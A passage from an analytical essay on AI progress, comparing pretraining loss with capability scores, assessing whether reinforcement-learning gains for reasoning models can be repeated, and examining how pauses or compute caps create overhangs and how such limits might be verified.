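The R1-Zero result covers only one model and a few benchmarks. In December 2026, Kaplan published a broader comparison in reply to the limits that Pachocki had proposed. It compares the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). The table gives the figures as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports nearly the same figures, some of them rounded.

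| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure them on different text and in different units. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5, a larger model without RL for reasoning, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It still beat GPT-4o by 10 points, so better pretraining still helped. The larger of the two increases among the Claude models came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

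The scores look sound. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on its public index, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. For comparison with the 22 points, models without reasoning have gained about 6 points a year on that index.

RL alone may not have produced the whole difference. A reasoning model's score also includes the benefit of reasoning for longer when it is used. Companies also now often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL, in which the model learns from large amounts of synthetic reasoning text. According to 张, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said on Patel's podcast that this stage takes a model about 80% of the way to its final form and that RL then refines it. His estimate is about current practice and may not apply to o1 or o3. The exact split matters little to someone who tracks only pretraining loss, because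 a loss measured before mid-training misses the gains from both stages.

Kaplan, as quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. OpenAI's longer record fits this. Mowshowitz observes that its pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. However, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published curve may not correct for this. That would affect a comparison across the whole period, but it should not affect one among GPT-4o, o1 and o3 unless the company changed the tokenizer again.

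### Whether the gain can be repeated

In October 2025, Ord argued that it mostly could not. He started from the slopes of the o1 charts, which imply that RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as reasoning length to achieve the same improvement. Using ten times more RL compute improves performance about as much as tripling the length of the reasoning, and using 10,000 times more improves it about as much as reasoning 100 times longer. Later models seemed to confirm the pattern. Ord assumes that OpenAI used about ten times more RL for o3 than for o1, and o1 roughly matches o3 when it uses three times as many tokens.

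Ord then compares RL scaling with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Existing estimates equate that increase with letting a model reason for about 1,000 times longer, which by Ord's rule would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

He estimated that companies had already increased RL compute by about that much, from a starting point so small that their total training cost at most doubled. Taken at face value, these figures mean that companies got the equivalent of a 100-fold increase in pretraining for at most twice the cost. This was possible only while RL remained a minor expense. A chart from xAI suggested that the company had used about as much compute on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4, released in July 2025. When the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by a factor of (1 + 10) / 2 =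 5.5, and another millionfold increase is out of reach.

The numbers in this argument are rough because they come from a handful of charts, some without labelled axes, and mostly concern one mathematics competition. The amounts of RL used to train o3 and GPT-5 are guesses. The argument about cost is stronger, because it follows from arithmetic once RL makes up a large part of the budget. Even so, Ord's calculation of the return on more compute assumes that the method and the range of tasks stay the same, and developers have been changing both.

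RL has its own innovations whose benefits depend on scale. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO, an older method that trains a second network (the critic) to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. The comparison covered more than 1,200 training runs, on tasks ranging from simulated control problems to mathematics and long jobs at a computer terminal. The critic saved enough attempts to justify the extra computation it required when compute was limited, but with a lot of compute, GRPO could match PPO using less training compute. A developer that chose between the two methods in small runs might therefore pick the one that is less efficient at full size. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches of attempts to catch up.

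The range of tasks has grown as well. Anthropic now runs thousands of RL environments, each a type of task with its own way of scoring attempts, according to 机器之心. Each new environment can have its own early phase in which gains take little compute. Ord's curves for AIME can't show this because they track one kind of task that was in the training mix from the beginning.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of Ord's forecast. Lambert, who leads the research organisation Trillium Labs, says that complete post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, is becoming unaffordable for many groups, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023. This is what one would expect if the cheap phase had ended. The evidence is less favourable to Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled, because Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve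 is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that the sample of held-out text is small.

Models have also continued to gain capability with little change in loss. Between Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.248 and the AECI score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while the later Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4, though the unreleased model may simply have had less post-training. These differences of four or five points are much smaller than the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, but the first took only about two months. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, according to a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that Faisal reports, so these gains did not require the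 enormous runs that Ord's arithmetic might suggest. The move to reasoning models seems to have brought an unusually large one-time gain, followed by smaller ones that are still arriving.

### New abilities or latent ones

One view is that RL makes a model reliably use the many abilities it gained in pretraining but seldom uses. The other is that RL can teach abilities the pretrained model did not have in any form. How much RL can still add depends partly on which view is right.

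Guo and colleagues lean towards the first view, concluding that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which hard questions and a reliable checker can bring out. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Some web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although the team had not collected them deliberately. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and RL could reinforce the good ones.

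The rewards in RL also carry enough information to select among existing habits but far too little to supply a large body of new knowledge. A correctness check provides at most one bit, so the 5.3 million attempts in the R1-Zero run yielded less than a megabyte, compared with trillions of tokens of text in pretraining. On Patel's podcast, O'Neill said that RL changes a model's parameters very little, which preserves its general abilities but also limits how much new knowledge it can absorb. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, added that models trained with RL keep returning to the same story themes and character names. This would happen if RL mainly concentrated a model on part of its existing repertoire.

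RL can still add a lot of capability despite the limit on information. Game-playing systems have learnt to beat the best humans from little more than wins and losses, because they generated their own experience and built on each improvement. Ord, who is otherwise sceptical of RL's prospects, accepts that it has taken systems past human level with approaches absent from their training data. A language model can also build on its improvements. It learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may raise its success rate on that problem just above zero, and RL can then train it on the problem directly.

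One way to test for latent ability is to give the pretrained model many attempts at each problem. If its success rate on one attempt is *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. At a success rate of 0.5%, it needs about 460 attempts for a 90% chance of solving the problem. If the model after RL solves only problems that the pretrained model can also solve within a few hundred attempts, RL has made existing abilities reliable without adding new ones.

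On long tasks, the two views become hard to tell apart. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the task less than once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, it will complete the task 82% of the time. The ability was latent in the sense that the earlier model already had every individual skill, but that model was of no practical use for the task, and an ordinary evaluation would have scored it zero. For safety purposes, the improvement counts as a new capability even if the first view is entirely correct.

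### The size of the next surprise

If RL mainly draws out latent abilities, the pretrained model sets a limit on the next gain. A developer can try to estimate that limit beforehand, for example by giving the model hundreds of attempts at tasks that would be dangerous if it could do them reliably. The estimate will be too low for long tasks, for the reason just given. The gain can also come quickly and cheaply, as it did for DeepSeek, and anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can try to produce it, even after the original developer has finished its evaluation. Each better pretrained model raises the limit. Millidge says this is why companies keep training new ones, since continued training on the same model eventually brings diminishing returns. On this view, the rapid fall in pretraining loss during 2026 has given RL more latent abilities to draw out.

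If RL creates new abilities, tests of the pretrained model are a poor guide to the outcome. The developer then has to rely on evaluations during the RL run. It has some chance of catching a new ability in time, because learning one from such sparse rewards should take many steps. The jump after DeepSeek changed the maximum length suggests that, besides testing on a fixed schedule, the developer should test again after changing the training settings or the allowed length of reasoning.

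By Ord's conversion, a tenfold increase in RL compute, as developers now practise RL, has the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by about 2.2. For a developer that already uses equal compute for both, it would multiply total training compute by 5.5, which is hard to overlook and adds less capability than the same compute would in pretraining. Even an RL method 1,000 times more efficient would only match a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, on the kinds of task his data cover.

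The first reasoning models were such a large surprise because developers had spent almost nothing on RL for reasoning, so they could increase it a millionfold before it took up much of their budgets. A comparable surprise is therefore more likely to come from a kind of training or a domain of tasks on which they have so far spent very little.

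## How unused compute and unused algorithms build up

Ordinary development left an overhang of chips and pretrained models that let RL for reasoning grow so quickly. Caution can also create an overhang. If a company or government holds back large training runs while chip purchases and research continue, the next large run can use all the accumulated chips and research. A slowdown meant to keep steps small could therefore make the first step after it unusually large.

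### What accumulates and what releases it

Some unused compute is idle, which in Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) includes spare chips, downtime and new racks that have not started work. Other compute is in use, such as chips that answer customers' requests, but a company can move it to training when it chooses. In their example, which uses illustrative percentages, a company leaves 7% of its compute idle and uses 19% to serve customers and 64% to make its models more capable. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, companies could keep scaling training compute by 5× a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute, even if the total grew more slowly.

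Unused algorithms build up when researchers have found better methods but their company has not yet used them in a large run. This happens between any two large runs, and a limit on large runs prolongs it. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies under a limit on pretraining loss could spend the time finding better ways to train models. The company then benefits from the accumulated methods in its next large run. A competitor with spare compute can also benefit if the methods are leaked or stolen. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell suddenly in 2026, which may have happened because the company started using several accumulated methods at once.

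Unused model abilities build up too. A pretrained model may have skills that nobody has yet drawn out, or a company may have finished a model that it does not yet let customers or its own researchers use. Further training, longer reasoning or the end of a waiting period makes these abilities available.

| What accumulates | What releases it | What a developer can examine beforehand |
|---|---|---|
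| Idle or reassignable compute | A decision to move chips to training, or the end of a limit on large runs | The number of chips and their current use |
| Algorithms not yet used in a large run | The next large run, or a leak to a developer with spare compute | Results from smaller runs |
| Model abilities not yet drawn out or deployed | Further training, longer reasoning or deployment | The model itself |

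Unused compute and unused algorithms are harder to judge than the unused abilities of a finished model. A developer can test for those abilities before anyone relies on the model, but the effects of unused compute and algorithms multiply together in a model that does not exist yet.

### The early idea of hardware overhang

The idea is older than large language models. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined that computing power would keep getting cheaper while researchers struggled to find the algorithms for general intelligence. By the time someone found them, there would be a "computing overhang", enough cheap hardware to run many copies of the new system or to run it very fast. Nick Bostrom discussed the same possibility as "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014), as one reason why a machine might pass quickly from human-level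 to far greater intelligence. In this scenario, the overhang builds up even though nobody restricts computing, because the hardware is of little use for general intelligence until the algorithm is found.

Language models fit the scenario only partly. Their developers find new algorithms by running experiments on the same kind of chips they use for training, so hardware and algorithms have tended to advance together. Reinforcement learning for reasoning came closer to the scenario, because companies already had chips to run it on.

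In later debates about pausing AI, "overhang" took on a different meaning. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by scaling up training compute. In this sense, compute goes unused because a policy restricts it, and companies can use it once the policy ends.

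The older concern about copies still applies. AI Impacts points out in a reply to a reader that after a single training run, anyone with the model's parameters could run many copies of a system with a level of capability that nobody had before. The reader had estimated that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run.

### A one-year halt in numbers

Suppose that large training runs stop for a year while chip purchases and small experiments continue. The growth rates here are illustrative. During the year, the compute available for a single run grows 4×, and better algorithms make each operation 3× as effective. The first run after the halt can then increase effective compute by

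4 × 3 = 12×

A developer that evaluates its models at every fourfold increase would cover about 1.8 of these steps (log<sub>4</sub>(12)) in that one run. If it had trained larger models throughout the year, it would have reached the first evaluation point after about seven months and could have corrected problems before going further.

The developer does not have to use the whole 12×. To move exactly one step, it needs only a third more compute than in its last run, because the algorithms supply the remaining factor of three. But its competitors have also had a year to accumulate chips and methods, and if it holds back, one of them may overtake it.

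Whether the halt gains any time depends on how far away the dangerous level of capability is. Without a halt, at 12× a year, the developer reaches 4× after about seven months and 64× after about twenty. If models become dangerous at 4×, the halt postpones the danger from month seven to month twelve. If they become dangerous at 64×, the halt gains nothing. The developer catches up with its old path in month twelve and still reaches 64× in month twenty, but without having studied the models it would have built in between. (These figures leave out the time that training itself takes.)

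The result changes if the halt also discourages investment and research. Suppose compute grows only 2× during the year and efficiency only 1.5×. The first run after the halt can then use 3× as much effective compute as the last run before it, a manageable increase of less than one evaluation step. If growth then returns to 12× a year, the developer catches up only partially, reaching 64× about seven months later than it would have without the halt.

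### How much of the lost growth returns

The case against pausing usually assumes that AI capabilities would almost fully catch up after the pause. Opponents of a pause prefer two years of steady progress to two years of none followed by a jump of the same size, because steady progress gives safety researchers more time with models that resemble the dangerous ones. It also gives governments, standard-setters and auditors more time to adapt. A sudden jump removes the time near the end, which is the most valuable because researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of the threat. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position, though he supports preparing ways to control its speed.

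AI Impacts argues that a restriction on training compute can cause such a jump only if two conditions are met. The restriction has to end suddenly, or companies have to find a way around it, and progress has to return largely to where it would have been. AI Impacts compares two simple models of the second condition. In one, companies catch up with an underlying curve that kept rising during the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a one-year pause delays everything by a year and creates no jump. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't say where.

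AI companies would probably not catch up fully after a pause. A company that has already done a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP will do better at 10<sup>28</sup> than one that tries the larger run without that experience. More capable models also bring in revenue, investors and skilled staff, and they help with research, so a pause in building them slows the growth of the resources needed for later progress. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, adds that demand for chips, supporting infrastructure and researchers would all fall. Much of AI development has to happen in sequence, so a company could not do several years of it in a few months after a pause.

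According to the essay, many opponents of a pause think that most useful alignment work will take place in the last year or two before superhuman AI. If companies take a year or two to use up the overhang, researchers still have that time to work with increasingly capable models and lose little. A pause would deprive them of much of that time only if companies used up the overhang within months.

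Several readers replied that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs. Chip makers would still sell to customers who run existing models or play video games, and hobbyists would still improve the software. One reader thought that such a pause would retain about 90% of the overhang problem. Another calculated how much larger a training run could be after three years, assuming that a given sum would buy 4× as much compute each year, that algorithms would improve as fast as hardware, and that spending on the largest run would double annually. The result was 64 × 64 × 8, or about 32,000×, which equals 7.5 steps of 4×.

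The assumption about chips is the weakest part of that calculation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites gains of about 1.3× a year in computing power per dollar and 3× a year in algorithmic efficiency. With these rates and the same growth in spending, the three-year total falls to about 470×, or 4.4 steps. That is still a very large jump, but it assumes that companies keep increasing their budgets for training runs while those runs are prohibited.

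The size of the overhang also depends on what the restriction covers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the logarithm of the length of tasks AI systems can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the logarithm does too. Under those assumptions, limiting the supply of chips would leave a smaller overhang, because companies would have less compute for training and for discovering algorithms. A limit on large runs alone does not reduce the supply of chips, and it may free some of them for experiments.

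AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases where an important input to a technology, such as the engine in a vehicle, improved while the technology itself did not. It found that such cases were uncommon, with land speed records as a partial exception. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong suggested naval arms control between the world wars as another example. The Washington Naval Conference largely stopped the construction of new battleship fleets, and after the treaty lapsed in 1936, the US fleet grew close to tenfold in four years. By the reader's count, the new ships included only 10 battleships but 141 aircraft carriers. The Second World War explains much of this growth, so the case is poor evidence that the treaty caused it. But it does suggest that when a limit ends, builders may put their resources into a different design from the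 one the limit covered.

### What each kind of slowdown leaves behind

In December 2026, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, responded to Pachocki's proposal for common limits by comparing the overhangs that different ways of slowing AI would create. Almost every proposal for slowing AI leaves an overhang of some kind. If companies may not train models below a certain pretraining loss, they still have a reason to look for better algorithms, which then accumulate unused. If companies must move compute from research to other work, the compute accumulates, and they can move it back later. If companies must wait before deploying a finished model, its abilities accumulate.

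They still support a limit on pretraining loss, because an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained by the delay. The jump may also never come, because a limit can stay in place or rise gradually. The one-year example is consistent with the first point, since the halt gained five months when the dangerous level was one step away and no time when it was three steps away.

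The limit Pachocki proposed would create a smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because companies could keep improving their models after pretraining. For the same reason, it would slow AI progress less. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into an AI system that matches the best human researchers. They think such a system could then probably build still more capable ones without a lower loss.

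In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress might continue under such a limit. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from each model's release date and the loss of the pretrained model behind it. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). The ratio changed little when he measured loss on web text instead of code.

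On these figures, a one-year limit would hold back about six points. Gaining them all at once would be a noticeable jump, though much smaller than the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. Both the slowdown and the later jump could be less than six points, because companies that could no longer lower their pretraining loss would probably work harder on post-training. Ivanov also doubts that the ratio transfers well to the leading closed models.

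The method of delay can matter more than its length. Anthropic recently decided to postpone a pretraining run by six weeks while its research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that his group's model estimates this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. By contrast, the model estimates that if Anthropic kept every new AI system out of its own AI research for 14 days, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, because each wait would slow the research that leads to later systems.

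A slowdown is likely to backfire if it stops only the largest runs, ends abruptly and leaves companies free to use everything they have accumulated, especially if the dangerous level lies well beyond the point where they catch up. It is more likely to help if it also slows the growth of chips and algorithms, or if dangerous models would otherwise arrive during the slowdown. The extra time must also be useful, for example for improving security before a dangerous model exists. AI Impacts recommends that before a ceiling is imposed, there should be a plan for what will replace it, such as safety audits of each run or a ceiling that rises gradually. In the one-year example, allowing only one 4× step at a time after the halt would split the jump of 1.8 steps into stages.

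### Limits on algorithmic research

The main argument for slowing research as well as training is that companies cannot stockpile algorithms that nobody has found. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only training runs creates a "software overhang", followed by sudden progress when a regulator approves the runs. Competitors could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would support Pachocki's proposal much more strongly if it included measures against this accumulation.

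Larsen and Dean propose limiting researchers' compute by capping the share that a company spends on making its models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The cap reduces the algorithm overhang but leaves a compute overhang. The website version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* by Dean and Larsen (2026), gives the example of cutting this share from 66% to 20%. If the cap then ended, researchers could have 3.3 times as much compute almost immediately.

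The surplus could become much larger over a long agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares compute that companies are not using for capabilities research to "dry tinder", because it could fuel very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. To address this danger, the group proposes a plan for "mutually assured compute destruction" between the countries involved. It considers this less important for a purely domestic slowdown, which it expects to last a year or so at most.

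The same proposal also suggests that, for help with research, companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. While the rule is in force, better research assistants keep arriving, nine months late, so there is no sudden jump. If the rule ended overnight, researchers would gain nine months of progress in their tools at once. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a compute cap about as good as such a lag or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has longer-term benefits.

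Slowing research may also have a disadvantage. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* presents a simple model in which pausing software progress can greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff if advanced AI is near. Undiscovered improvements count as an overhang in this model, and investment and hardware may continue to grow during the pause. Compared with no pause, a company can then run more AI systems once they can do research, and those systems have more left to discover. This objection to slowing research is weaker while humans still do most of the discovering, because finding new methods takes them time, whereas a company can use a known method in its next run. It is strongest if the limit on research ends just when AI systems can take over that work.

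Researchers may also need little compute to make discoveries. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total compute used in the experiments reported in the original paper and the speed of the hardware. He found that about half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. About half would also have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100 chips, which is very little hardware for a modern AI company.

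The two caps restrict different kinds of research. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, in many cases because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, used few operations but ran on hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations per second. The original Transformer used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and a single machine with eight older chips, yet it accounted for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. A discovery that takes little compute can therefore have very large consequences once developers use it at scale.

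Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later work needed to confirm that an innovation helps large models, so actual research takes more compute than his figures suggest. Some of the algorithms that accumulate during a halt will therefore be promising ideas that nobody has tested at full size, and part of the apparent overhang may disappear when developers try them. But researchers under a cap would probably save compute by running smaller experiments and abandoning weak ideas sooner. His data cover only published pretraining methods, not those that closed companies keep secret or the methods behind RL for reasoning.

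Discovering new algorithms is taking more compute, which may make compute caps more effective. Among the innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the total number of operations grew by about 2.5× a year. If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to roughly 1,000 H100s. A cap at those levels might slow research, though it would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in 2025. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

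### Verifying limits on research

A large training run occupies many chips for a long time, but the experiments behind a new algorithm can be small. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The proposal would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require developers to declare runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and get approval for them. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 1/250 of the lower threshold, so a limit on run size cannot by itself prevent a comparable discovery.

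To enforce limits on research compute, Lifland proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that independent auditors check the records. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see does the work the company claims, and that the company has no hidden compute. They would need to check for hidden compute under almost any restriction. A company could do forbidden research in a data centre that the auditors don't know about, or have another company's model do part of the work.

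The auditors would also need to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, and many projects do both. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but acknowledge that many borderline cases remain. They also consider their basic auditing method too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong incentives to cheat, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap could use up to 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

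Publishing research could make some of these judgements unnecessary. In the AI Futures Project's plan, companies would spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. Companies would have little reason to use this compute to improve their models, because each would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The group has recommended that an international agreement make all AI research public. Regulators would then know which algorithms were available and could account for them when setting the size of the next step, but anyone with enough unmonitored compute could use them too.

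The amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model may have fallen. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the plan for open research relied on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit the published methods. backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure of training runs below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP undermines this plan, because a smaller hidden cluster may be able to produce a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that the consequences depend on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Each efficiency gain lowers the compute requirement, so under an agreement to publish algorithms, monitors have to track smaller clusters over time.

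## How large and how sudden the jumps since 2024 have been

When a company starts using an overhang of accumulated chips and methods, its scores should rise suddenly and then grow at the old rate, because the gain from the overhang comes only once. If researchers have instead begun to find improvements faster, growth speeds up and stays faster. Charts of AI progress since 2024 contain several breaks in trend, and people disagree about which pattern they follow.

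### One-time jumps and changes of slope

Suppose a capability score has grown along a straight line, a + bt, where t is time in years and b is the yearly gain. A one-time jump at time t<sub>0</sub> adds a fixed amount J to every later score, while a change of d in the slope adds d(t − t<sub>0</sub>), which keeps growing. A developer that evaluates its models every six months would see one unusually large step after a jump, and then its old schedule would work again. If the slope doubled instead, every six-month interval would contain as much progress as a year did before, until the developer changed the schedule.

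A one-time jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress look alike at first. If the trend is 15 points a year and a new model comes out every three months, a jump of 6 points puts the next three models 6 points above the old trend line. Doubling the slope puts them 3.75, 7.5 and 11.25 points above it. The two cases differ by only about 2 points for the first two models and about 5 points for the third, nine months after the break. The scores are too imprecise for a 5-point difference to settle which case occurred. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152 on its Capabilities Index, with an uncertainty interval from 149 to 157.

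Such a trend is based on few models, because most analyses include only those that set a record when they were released. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original study of AI task lengths that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points. Results from later models confirmed that progress had sped up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves for each measure of progress, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early AI models, checked how well it predicted the models of the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. The ranking of the curves often changed when they dropped individual models, and several accelerating curves predicted about equally well. The researchers could therefore establish that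 progress had sped up, but not how fast it was now going.

### How the two main measures work

The ECI combines 37 benchmarks, by the count in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* No single benchmark covers the whole period, since the old ones are too easy for new models and the new ones too hard for old models. Epoch AI's statistical model therefore gives each AI model one ability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, b, and a steepness, a. The expected score is

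1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the ability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the known scores, and overlapping benchmarks link early models to late ones. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a 10-point difference means little until it is converted into months of normal progress.

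METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a human expert. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes, METR timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave AI agents the same tasks. The AI's success rate falls as the human time grows, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which a fitted curve puts its chance of success at one half. Because the horizon is measured in human time, an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

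The growth rate of these horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the normal difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift all models' horizons in the same direction, so it affects comparisons between models less than it affects any single horizon.

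The same multiple of the time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the easy range before the end of 2024, so their progress up to then may have been slower than it looks on METR's chart, and the later acceleration larger.

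### The 2024 break

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% from October 2024, much less than the 90% acceleration on its own index.

Other estimates of how fast the horizons are growing are higher, mainly because they cover different periods. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which makes the latest rate about 1.6 times the historical one. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, half the original seven months. This raises a horizon's yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to more than tenfold.

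Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted new scores, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. Reasoning models showed both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. On the ECI, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

The ECI break falls in April 2024, but OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September. The break may appear early because the fitted line can bend but can't jump. If the frontier jumped by J points in September and also began to climb 15 points a year instead of 8, the new line extended backwards would meet the old one J/7 years before September. For the lines to meet in April, five months earlier, J has to be about 3 points. The first reasoning models would then have brought a one-time gain worth four or five months of the old trend, with the steeper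 slope accounting for all progress since. However, the data can't rule out a real acceleration in the spring of 2024, perhaps from earlier and less visible uses of reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear how general the break was. Three of Epoch AI's four measures accelerated: the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, did not. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a break. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL works best. Nobody has shown a similar break for work that is hard to check.

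Even in the favoured subjects, the change was smaller than some people had expected. Greenblatt had thought that greatly expanding RL could plausibly bring a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. He found that progress was somewhat faster than before but included no very large jumps, even though companies had scaled up RL enormously and several had trained models much larger than GPT-4.

### OpenAI's fall in pretraining loss

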